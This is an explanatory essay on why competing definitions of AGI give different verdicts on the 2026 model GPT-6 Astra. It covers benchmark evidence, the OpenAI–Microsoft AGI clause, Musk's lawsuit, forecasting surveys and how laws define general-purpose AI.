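The measure shows unevenness that a total score hides, and it doesn't require dividing tasks into subjects first. But it does need a scale of difficulty, which is hard to choose for language models. For a person, remembering yesterday's conversation is far easier than calculus, but GPT-5 got full marks for calculus and none for memory. It would therefore look very uneven on a human scale of difficulty, but much more general on a scale based on what is hard for language models. Researchers can also set difficulty by the resources a task requires, such as the number of items to keep in mind. This avoids choosing between people and machines, but it works only for some tasks.

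Morris, Altman and colleagues measure unevenness, or "jaggedness", more simply. They express each score as a number of standard deviations above or below the human average, cap extreme values, and take the standard deviation of the results. In their two-benchmark example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on ARC-AGI-1, which gives a jaggedness of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 above the average, and jaggedness fell to 0.91. A system that was equally bad at everything would have a jaggedness of 0, so Morris and colleagues use the index alongside the Levels of AGI. They now describe a system's level as the floor of its abilities, which is a harder standard to meet than the 2023 wording, which referred to "most" tasks.

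### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This is the best-known economic definition, and it later appeared in a contract with Microsoft. Anyone applying it would first have to settle several questions, even though it looks like a plain factual test.

"Most" in the OpenAI charter's definition could refer to hours or to pay. Office work might take up 45% of an economy's hours and earn 60% of its wages, with manual work accounting for the rest. A system that beat people at all office work and no manual work would then be AGI if we count wages, but not if we count hours. The charter also doesn't exclude physical work. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues suspect that OpenAI didn't mean to include it, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

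"Humans" in the charter's definition could mean typical workers or the best ones. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues place the charter's threshold at their Exceptional level, the 99th percentile of skilled adults. But a system that did most jobs slightly better than the median worker would outperform most of the people who do them, so it would meet the definition taken literally, and its performance would be closer to their Competent level.

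It is also unclear whether a system has to do the work or only be able to do it. Law, cost or public opinion may keep a capable system from being used, and Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues think that the ability should be enough. A task may also stop being especially valuable once machines do it cheaply, so "most economically valuable work" covers different tasks in 2026 than it did in 2018.

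A convincing test would therefore start from a fixed list of jobs, weighted by hours or pay in a stated year. Testers would give the system whole jobs, including the parts where instructions are vague and something goes wrong, and nobody would step in to help. They would compare its results with those of ordinary workers in the same jobs. The system would meet the definition if it did better than the workers in jobs that made up more than half of the weighted total.

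The evidence from 2026 falls far short of this standard. In the spring, GPT-5.5 came top of an index that combines ten tests of economically useful tasks, three points ahead of its nearest rivals. The index ranks models against one another and doesn't show how many jobs they could do better than the people who hold them. The robot model π0.7 could fold shirts but needed spoken guidance for longer, unfamiliar tasks. These results are impressive, but they concern tasks rather than whole jobs, and a robot that needs guidance is not yet "highly autonomous".

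Revenue wouldn't show that a company had built AGI either. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a test in which an AI gets $100,000 and has a few months to turn it into $1 million. Someone could at least run this test, but the same objection applies, because a system that was good at only one kind of trading might pass.

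Some abilities also have no clear market price, and it isn't obvious that wages measure intelligence. Morris and colleagues think that uneven systems could replace workers in particular industries well before reaching the higher levels of AGI, if they were reasonably competent at everything and very good at what the industry needed. Very uneven systems might instead work alongside people, who would do what the systems couldn't.

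The charter does not mention learning. Most jobs involve some, because each employer has its own procedures and these change. But a model could outperform people at most paid work without learning anything on the job if its developer collected new data from every workplace and retrained it each month.

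## Why does the same system count as AGI under one definition and not another?

If AGI means a system that can handle a wide range of tasks, then GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is AGI, and so were its predecessors. Under most stricter definitions, nobody knows whether Astra qualifies, because nobody has run the necessary tests. The people who argued about Astra that month disagreed partly about what to measure and partly about how it would perform on tests that hadn't been run.

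### What Brockman and Huang said

Press accounts differ on whether OpenAI declared that it had built AGI. The company's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model the world's most intelligent but doesn't call it AGI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made that claim at a press briefing, as his own opinion. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he said of AGI's arrival, "I think it might be about this model", and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) quotes a blunter remark of his from the *Washington Post*, "I think we're there."

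When a journalist asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman said that no contract still depended on the term and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report by The New Stack that Siegler quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

Brockman was vaguer still in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said "we're into the AGI era now", but he wasn't sure which model had begun it: "maybe it was the previous model, maybe it's Astra, maybe it's the next model". He expected one of them to cross most people's threshold. This is a forecast about when people will agree to use a word, and no test of Astra could confirm or refute it. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) compares naming the start of the AGI era to naming the start of the smartphone era, which didn't require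 the first smartphone to have every feature of today's.

Jensen Huang of NVIDIA was less guarded, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he credited Astra and promised 400,000 more of the chips that such models run on. He had already made one such claim that year. In March, according to Fortune (2026), the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it until it was worth $1 billion, and Huang said that AGI in this sense had already been achieved. Between the two claims, TechSpot reports, he told an earnings call that AGI was a senseless milestone. Of the two claims, only the March one came with a test for AGI, and the test was an odd one.

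### Marcus's reply and the ten tasks

Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him saying Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

Marcus pointed to a test that he had already agreed with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected much faster progress than Marcus did. In December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set out ten tasks and a bet. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. They chose tasks at three levels of human ability:

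- Four are within reach of ordinary adults: following a new film well enough to laugh in the right places and explain the twist, doing the same for a new novel, writing accurate short biographies and obituaries, and learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours.
- Two need an expert: writing persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's instructions.
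- Four are at the limit of what anyone can do: writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays worthy of an Oscar, making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, and turning arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Both men agreed that success at eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality. Failure would be much weaker evidence against it, because a system that did all the ordinary and expert tasks would have only six and would still need two of the hardest four, which hardly any human could manage. ARC-AGI-3 has the opposite limitation, since failing it rules out AGI but passing it doesn't establish AGI.

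Forrester complains that several of the ten tasks describe superintelligence, and that Marcus had helped develop a definition with a much lower standard, the AGI Score, which compares AI with a well-educated adult. The complaint is fair if the tasks are treated as a definition, but Marcus and Brundage offered them only as strong evidence. They also published the tasks 20 months before Astra, so Marcus didn't raise the standard to exclude it.

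On 10 September the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, compared Astra with tests researchers had proposed over several decades. It concluded that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted. For two of the oldest tests, its table lists only evidence from earlier GPT models. These are Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, and the Lovelace Test, in which it has to make something its designers can't explain. The AGI Society also reviewed tests that need a body, such as Steve Wozniak's, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar house.

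### Verdicts on Astra

ARC Prize and Forrester have published verdicts of their own. The other verdicts below come from applying each definition to Astra's published results.

| Definition | Verdict on Astra | Evidence | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Yes, like the chatbots of 2023 | Works with text, code and ordinary software | Little that matters here |
| Many tasks with positive transfer (the 2018 wording) | Almost certainly yes | Smaller language models show transfer between some subjects | Transfer in Astra itself |
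| First stage of AGI (Forrester) | Yes, "barely competent" | Writes its own tools and learns within a session | Adapting to a colleague over months |
| Any human skill, acquired as efficiently as a human can (ARC Prize) | Not shown | Beat the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels | Nearly all other skills |
| Improving its own ability to learn (Voss) | Not shown | Can keep notes for later use | Whether its hundredth job is easier than its first |
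| Levels of AGI | At least Emerging; perhaps Competent | High scores in mathematics, coding and science | Most mental tasks, against skilled adults |
| AGI Score | Unknown | GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025 | All ten abilities, above all lasting memory |
| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Not shown | 72.6% on a test of computer use | Whole jobs, against the people who do them |
| Eight of ten tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | No ruling yet | Learns new puzzle games; formalised a major proof | Films, novels, obituaries, books |
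| Universal intelligence | None possible | The formula gives a score and no pass mark | The score itself |
| Anything a person can do, including physical work | Almost certainly not | Robots still need guidance on long, unfamiliar jobs | Astra in charge of a robot |

Only the least demanding definitions clearly count the system as AGI. Forrester defines AGI as software that can act autonomously across domains, but it also counts systems at the first of its four stages as AGI, and that stage requires only that a system act within a specific domain under close supervision. A system that did no more than this would seem to fail Forrester's own definition.

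It is also hard to tell from high scores whether a system is AGI. Astra got 41.4% on AutomationBench, a benchmark of professional work, and 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI gives no human score for either, so the scores can't be used to tell whether Astra is better than the people whose work it might do.

### What makes the verdicts differ

Definitions of AGI differ in which achievements count. In a demonstration that Axios describes, Astra formatted a legal contract. Under a performance definition, that counts on its own. Under a learning-based definition, it matters whether Astra picked up a firm's house style from a few examples or already knew from training how contracts look. Under an economic definition, it counts only if the firm no longer needs the person who used to format its contracts.

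*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* sorts definitions by this "unit of achievement" and says the best-known ones measure three different quantities rather than giving three estimates of one. Similarly, a tall, thin man is bigger than a short, heavy one by height but smaller by weight, and measuring them more carefully won't settle which is bigger.

The same paper applied several definitions to a single claim, that current models were AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only the performance-based approach supported the claim. The approaches based on levels, human mental tests and skill acquisition did not, and the claim could not be judged under the economic approach without evidence that machines had replaced workers. One author did all the scoring, and some of it is now out of date. For skill acquisition, the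 paper's evidence included a best contest score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2. Astra has since scored 95% on that test, using far more computing than the contest allows.

Early in 2026, Marcus argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people who announce AGI confuse performance on tasks with intelligence and redefine what the term has historically meant. The first objection is a dispute over which achievement to count. The second is weaker, because the term never had a single meaning, as Gubrud's and Voss's definitions show.

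### Which people, and which tasks?

Whether a system reaches "human level" depends on which humans it is compared with. OpenAI has also defined AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked which humans OpenAI meant, at what, and with what tools. Suppose Astra writes better obituaries than most well-educated adults but worse ones than most professional obituary writers. It would then meet the AGI Score's standard for writing but fall short of the Competent level in Levels of AGI, which compares it only with people who have the skill.

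Todd argues for the stricter comparison because employers don't hire people at random. That is a good reason if the purpose is to predict what will happen to jobs, but a poor one for deciding whether a machine has the kind of intelligence that people have, because someone with no professional skill has that too.

The choice of tasks matters just as much. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, because they didn't want the bet to depend on advances in hardware and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. Those reasons are sensible for a bet but have nothing to do with what intelligence is. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, also leaves out physical work when he defines AGI as at least as good as people at nearly all the "cognitive things" they do. Wozniak's test includes physical work. Since Astra works through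 a computer, this choice can decide whether it counts as AGI before any testing begins.

Some people would include invention among the requirements for AGI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, according to Bauschard. Astra can't take this test because its training text already covers relativity, but there is other evidence that it can produce new results. Mathematicians had known for over a decade that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 246 of each other, and Julia Stadlmann had recently reduced that number to 240. Astra helped reduce it to 186. This is new mathematics, but it answers a question people had already posed, while Hassabis's test would require a new theory.

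### Averages and weak points

A definition of AGI may depend on a system's average ability or on its weakest one. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one number. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 60.9, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. By this average, Astra barely improved on its predecessor and wasn't the best model available. Anyone who calls Astra AGI because of its average performance should say the same of Claude Fable 5.1, and probably of GPT-5.6 Sol. People who thought Astra was different relied on particular results, such as its ARC-AGI-3 score and its ability to operate a computer.

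Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI institute, used the opposite standard. He told Information Age he was confident that an eight-year-old can do some trivial things that Astra can't. He is probably right. One such failure would disqualify Astra under a definition that requires a system to match all human mental abilities, but it would hardly matter under one that requires a system to match most of them.

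In early 2026 Todd listed several weaknesses that matter more than others because they limit so much else. Models were worse than almost anyone at managing work that lasts more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, and at learning from more than about a week's experience. They also often failed at simple web navigation. Astra appears to have narrowed the gap in web navigation a good deal, but its published results don't include any task like organising the bathroom work.

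### The model and what surrounds it

Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with a minimal harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning. The same model can therefore count as AGI under a definition that allows help from memory and tools, but not under one that requires the model to qualify by itself.

ARC Prize also tried a more advanced setup in which Astra could write and run programs. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote one program to find routes, one for combat, one for patrols, and a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize says this result shows what the model and its tools can do together and isn't comparable with the human results, because the human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

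Brockman told Stratechery that whether a system stores its memories in its weights or in a file of notes is a detail, and that the real question is whether it can learn and adapt as one would expect. This is reasonable, but it makes the answer depend on what the software around the model keeps. Forrester objects that what Astra learned in the ARC games was lost at the end of each run. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, Astra can keep notes and search earlier parts of a long job. The same weights might therefore pass a test of lasting learning in one product and fail it in another.

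Extra support doesn't always help, so a low score can come from a bad harness as well as from a weak model. Brockman said that OpenAI's staff had spent months writing instructions for their models, and that some of these now make Astra perform worse.

Companies also have more than one model. Within days of the two AGI claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases always have smooth solutions. An internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and OpenAI used Astra to formalise and verify it. AGI Society points out that abilities shown by several systems aren't necessarily abilities of any one of them. If separate systems' abilities could simply be added together, a company could assemble an "AGI" from a chess program, a translator and a robot that never exchanged information.

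Marcus and Brundage take a middle position. Ten completely separate systems wouldn't count, but developers may use modest resources to adapt a system to each task. They suggest about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Under a definition based on learning, that work would count against the system, because the engineers would be supplying some of the skill.

### Is "intelligence" an essentially contested concept?

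These choices explain why the verdicts differ, but not why people haven't agreed on one set of choices, as they have for the definition of the metre.

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that competent speakers will never stop disagreeing about how to apply certain words, such as "art" and "democracy". He called these essentially contested concepts. Calling a country a democracy partly describes it and partly praises it. Democracy also has several elements, including elections, equality and participation, which people can weigh differently even when they agree on all the facts about a country.

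*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* applies the idea to intelligence, which has several of the same features: it is a term of praise, it has many ingredients, new cases can change how people use it, and the rival sides know they are rivals. The paper leaves open whether intelligence also meets Gallie's condition that the rivals share an agreed example. A human being is an obvious candidate, since nearly every definition of AGI uses people as the standard. But the rivals admire different things about people. Chollet is impressed that they learn new skills from little experience, while OpenAI's charter is about the work they do.

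If Gallie's account is right, better machines alone won't end the argument about AGI. The events of September fit this fairly well. Most of those involved accepted Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score but disagreed about what it meant. People also evidently want to use the word even when they think little of it as a measurement. Huang called the milestone senseless shortly before announcing that the industry had reached it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" around the time his company's president was welcoming reporters to the AGI era.

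But people can also use Gallie's account to excuse vagueness they could easily avoid. Once someone fixes a list of jobs and a standard of comparison, testing could show whether Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The answer is unknown because nobody has done that testing, not because the question is essentially contested. Gallie's idea seems to explain why people keep fighting over the word "AGI" itself, but it doesn't show that the separate definitions can't be tested.

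### Getting close to a place with vague borders

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has a simpler explanation. He compares the disagreement to approaching a place that has no exact boundary. From Paris, "the Alps" is a clear destination, and nobody in the car needs to know where the mountains begin. In the foothills, one passenger thinks they have arrived and another doesn't, although both see the same hills.

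This explains the timing well. When every system was far below human level at almost everything, nearly all the stricter definitions led to the same answer, so it didn't matter which one a person had in mind. Small differences between definitions start to matter once systems come near the thresholds. The explanation also suggests that people who used the word loosely before weren't necessarily confused or dishonest.

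Which model is closer to AGI depends on the measure. Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead of Astra on the combined index and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects, where it scored 65.0% to Astra's 57.2%. Astra was ahead on AutomationBench, by 41.4% to 31.4%. A system can be far above the threshold for AGI in mathematics while still below it in lasting memory.

Irving's and Gallie's explanations lead to different expectations. If the problem is only a vague border, the argument should fade once a system meets every serious definition. If intelligence is essentially contested, people will raise new requirements even then. Both explanations could be partly right, since people can also have reasons to move a vague border.

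### No learner is general over every possible task

A more mathematical explanation is that complete generality is impossible, so each definition has to choose a limited set of tasks, and different people choose different sets. The support for this is David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem of 1996. In its simplest form, a task f assigns the answer 0 or 1 to each of a finite number of inputs. A learner sees the right answers for some inputs, the data d, and has to guess the rest. For any two learners A and B,

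Σ_f error(A, f, d) = Σ_f error(B, f, d)

The sum gives equal weight to every task that fits the data, and the error counts only inputs the learner hasn't seen.

Suppose a task assigns 0 or 1 to each of four inputs, and a learner has seen that the first three answers are 0. Two tasks fit this data, one where the fourth answer is 0 and one where it is 1. A learner that expects the pattern to continue is right on one task and wrong on the other, and so is a learner that expects it to break. With k unseen inputs, 2^k tasks fit the data, and any set of guesses is right half the time on average across those tasks.

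The theorem applies less widely than people sometimes suggest, because it averages over every possible task with equal weight, and almost all of those tasks are random noise. If a task gives a yes-or-no answer for each of 100 inputs, there are 2^100 possible tasks, and fewer than one in a thousand of them has a description more than ten bits shorter than the full list of answers. Real-world tasks tend to have patterns, which is why learning works. If simple tasks get more weight than complicated ones, as in Legg and Hutter's formula, the theorem no longer applies and some learners are better than others.

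The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so it can't show that people have general intelligence and Astra doesn't. It does show that a system can be general only over some range of tasks, which agrees with Goertzel's concession that no real system will be totally general. But most of the definitions in the table already use roughly the same range, the things that people can do. ARC Prize and the charter both start from human abilities and still require different achievements. The theorem therefore explains little of the disagreement about Astra.

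### Interests in the verdict

Many of the people who judged whether Astra was AGI had something to gain from the answer. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports Huang's statement that Astra had achieved AGI after training on 100,000 NVIDIA chips. In the same announcement, Huang promised hundreds of thousands more, so he was also advertising what his company sells. OpenAI was launching a product, and Siegler thinks Brockman was simply using "AGI" as the marketing term it has become.

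Sceptics and testers have interests too. Marcus is publicly known for doubting such claims and has a small bet at stake. ARC Prize would have less reason to build a fourth test if it declared that a system had reached AGI on the third. Forrester predicted in August 2025 that the first of its stages would arrive between 2026 and 2030, and its post announcing that the stage had arrived invites clients to book a session about it.

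People's interests don't reliably predict whether they will call a system AGI. Altman had at least as much reason as Brockman to announce AGI, but he called the term irrelevant. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. Interests also can't change the result of applying a fixed definition. GPT-5 got zero for lasting memory on the AGI Score, and it would have got the same result if OpenAI had written the test and the markers had followed the same rules.

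Interests can do more damage in the choice of definition, especially after the results are known. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* sensibly distinguishes whether a definition is false from whether it is suitable as a public standard. A definition from a company that profits from the verdict isn't false for that reason, but it is less suitable, just as people would distrust a safety standard written by the firm that has to meet it. It helps if the definition comes first. ARC Prize, Forrester, and Marcus and Brundage had all published their criteria before Astra existed, so anyone can check their verdicts against those criteria, whereas Huang's announcement gave people nothing to check.

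## What goes wrong when decisions depend on the word, and what could replace it?

When Greg Brockman suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, his remark had no legal effect. Until the end of April, a formal declaration of AGI by OpenAI would have started a process that could have ended Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue. Contracts, forecasts and laws need terms that people with conflicting interests can apply in the same way, and "AGI" isn't one. Some of the proposed replacements work better, but most leave part of the disagreement over AGI unresolved.

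### The AGI clause

When OpenAI and Microsoft announced their partnership in July 2019, OpenAI needed money for computing power but didn't want to change its focus by building a product. It said it would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", but not AGI itself, and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them.

The definition of AGI therefore determined what Microsoft had paid for. Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the contract, which became public as a trial exhibit, took its definition almost word for word from OpenAI's charter: a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board decided whether a system met this definition, according to a complaint by Elon Musk quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Battle of the Tech Titans, Musk v. Altman*. So OpenAI got to interpret a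 very vague definition, and it would keep its best technology to itself if it decided that a system qualified.

A later version was much more concrete. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report by the news site The Information that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

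Like Mustafa Suleyman's $1 million test, the $100 billion profit threshold is a poor test of intelligence, because a system that could learn any job might fail it if competition kept prices down. It makes more sense as a contract term, because Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI was able to pay its investors in full. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) says that Microsoft had invested about $13 billion by early 2023, so most of the $100 billion was probably Microsoft's own expected return. But the wording left room for dispute, since it required only the ability to generate the profits. A company that was losing money could have used a convincing forecast to argue that it met the test.

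In October 2025 the companies brought in outside judges. OpenAI would declare AGI, and an independent panel of experts would verify the declaration. The terms that OpenAI (2025) published made several things depend on AGI:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would last until AGI, as would its exclusive right to offer access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service.
- Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI.
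- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft's licence for models and products would run through 2032 in any case and now included models built after AGI, so much less was at stake than in 2019.

A panel keeps one party from judging its own case, but it doesn't settle what the judges should look for. The Decoder reported that the companies hadn't said who would be on the panel or what criteria it would use. Blaise Agüera y Arcas would presumably have voted yes on almost any recent model and Gary Marcus no, so the choice of experts could have decided the verdict. The two chief executives were also critical of the term. According to The Decoder, Sam Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella had said that it would be "nonsensical benchmark hacking"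 for his company to claim an AGI milestone.

In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed in a joint statement (OpenAI, 2026) that their contract's definition of AGI hadn't changed, but they didn't give the definition. The condition was gone by 27 April, when OpenAI (2026) announced that it would keep paying Microsoft through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but only up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison reads this as the end of the AGI clause.

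| Version | Test for AGI | Who decided | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board | Which technology Microsoft could use |
| 2023, as reported | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | Not public | Which technology Microsoft could use |
| October 2025 | Not public | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Exclusive rights, revenue share and access to research methods |
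| April 2026 | None | Nobody | Nothing |

OpenAI may have made a similar agreement with Amazon. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that $35 billion of the investment might depend on OpenAI reaching an AGI milestone or moving to list its shares. The signed agreement contains a milestone that would require Amazon to pay within five business days, but GeekWire found that the public filing conceals what it is.

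Altman told CNBC that OpenAI wasn't doing new deals "that stop when AGI gets reached". GeekWire takes this as a sign that the hidden milestone isn't AGI. But a payment triggered by AGI wouldn't end the deal, so his remark fits either reading. Brockman's statement in September that no contract still depended on the term is better evidence that the milestone isn't AGI. If it was, five days would have been very little time to settle a decades-old argument.

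### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its early years, tried to use the clause against the company. He first sued in March 2024 (SiliconANGLE, *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial*, 2026). In the complaint, he called GPT-4 "an AGI algorithm", which would put it outside Microsoft's licence, and quoted Microsoft's own researchers, who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an "early (yet still incomplete)" version of AGI. He also argued that OpenAI's new board, formed after the previous one briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023, lacked the expertise to decide independently whether the company had reached AGI.

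Musk refiled the case in federal court that August and asked the court to declare the licence void (Musk, 2024, *Complaint*). If the court found the licence valid, he wanted it to rule that GPT-4, two of its variants and OpenAI's later language models were AGI and therefore outside the licence. OpenAI denied both claims.

To rule on this, the court would only have had to decide what AGI meant in one contract, which defined it, rather than what AGI really is. GPT-4 would probably not have met that definition, because it's hard to believe that a model with an AGI Score of only 27% outperformed people at most paid work in 2023. The Microsoft researchers' phrase doesn't help much, because an incomplete version of AGI may not be AGI. Musk would have had a better case under a definition based on breadth, but the licence didn't use one.

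The question never reached a verdict. In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers allowed four claims against OpenAI to go to trial: fraud, constructive fraud, unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust (MLex, *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion*, 2026). All four concerned what OpenAI had promised to do with its money and technology. At the trial, she told the jury that "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI, as The Information reported. AGI still came up constantly, because OpenAI's mission is to make sure AGI benefits humanity.

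On 18 May, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. He had missed a three-year time limit, and the jury didn't rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original structure (Fortune, 2026). The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its finding the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk plans to appeal (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Even if he wins, the appeal is unlikely to produce a ruling on GPT-4, since the claims tried in May didn't depend on one.

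### How wording moves a forecast

Forecasters often avoid the word AGI and define the event themselves. In a 2023 survey, published in 2024, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers about two such events. "High-level machine intelligence" meant that AI could do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" meant that, for any occupation, someone could build machines to do the work better and more cheaply than people. The researchers' combined forecast was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

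These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation. For any year y, it should therefore be true that

P(every occupation by y) ≥ P(every task by y)

The forecasts put the dates for tasks and occupations in the wrong order, 69 years apart. Perhaps "task" makes people think of something short with a clear result, while "occupation" makes them think of nurses, judges and priests. Some respondents may also have doubted that customers would accept machines in these jobs, although the question was only about what was possible. Whatever the reason, two careful definitions of nearly the same event produced very different dates.

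The forecasts also change a lot from one survey to the next. In the previous survey, a year earlier, the dates were 2060 and 2164. Even when the definition stays the same, the question can take more than one form. AI Impacts asked some participants for the year in which an event would reach a given probability, and others for the probability that it would happen by a given year. Someone with consistent beliefs would give matching answers to both, but few people have a probability in mind for every year.

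A special term can become ambiguous too. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 for human-level machine intelligence, which it shortens to HLMI, the same abbreviation AI Impacts uses for its own term. But here HLMI means AI that is better than people at every *cognitive* task, so it excludes physical work such as laying bricks, and the AI doesn't have to be cheaper than people. The respondents were also different, having chosen to take part in a survey that, according to Epoch AI, helps track a view of the future in which automating AI research leads to a surge in capabilities. The two dates therefore don't show that experts brought their forecasts forward by 17 years.

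The same survey also included questions whose answers anyone could check at the end of 2025. The median forecast was about right on benchmark scores, too low on the growth of AI companies' revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Forecasters can learn from errors like these. They would have learned much less from a question about whether AGI would arrive by the end of September 2026, because Jensen Huang would have said it had and Marcus would have said it hadn't.

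But a question that is easy to check may not be the one people care about. Being right about benchmarks for a year is only weak evidence that the same forecasters are right about 2030, since a system can do well on benchmarks and still be unable to learn a job. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to ask directly about what matters. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, its panellists judged how large AI's impact will be by 2040, using a scale by the statistician Nate Silver that puts credit cards at level 7 and the rise of humans at level 10. In spring 2026 the panel expected a greater impact than it had the previous summer. Asking about impact avoids arguments over what counts as intelligence, though people could still disagree in 2040 about whether AI had reached level 8 or 9.

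### Definitions in law

The European Union's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models" and doesn't use the term AGI. It defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other systems. The definition doesn't compare models with people or require them to be able to learn anything new, so it is closest to the definition of AGI by breadth, and ordinary chatbots easily meet it.

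"Significant generality" is no more exact than "AGI". The European Commission's 2025 guidelines therefore add a rule of thumb: a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is one of them. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can add models below that threshold.

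American lawmakers have come closer to defining AGI. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, defines "artificial superintelligence" by three conditions. The system must be able to work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals, match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains, and potentially be able to modify itself in ways that could escape human control. The second condition leaves open which humans and which domains, as definitions of AGI do. But the bill uses a threshold of 10^26 training operations, rather than this definition, to decide which developers must submit their systems for evaluation. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same threshold.

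Counting operations works in law because a company can tell in advance whether a rule applies to it. But training computation measures what went into a system. Under Chollet's definition, a system that reached the same skill with a thousandth of the experience would be far more intelligent, yet it could fall below a threshold based on computation alone and be exempt from the rules. The Commission's power to add models by other criteria is a sensible precaution against this.

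### Toner's case for dropping the term

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, was on OpenAI's board until November 2023, when the board still decided what counted as AGI. She now thinks people should stop using the term. She compares AGI to a cloud, which looks like a single object only from far away, an argument much like Geoffrey Irving's comparison with the Alps.

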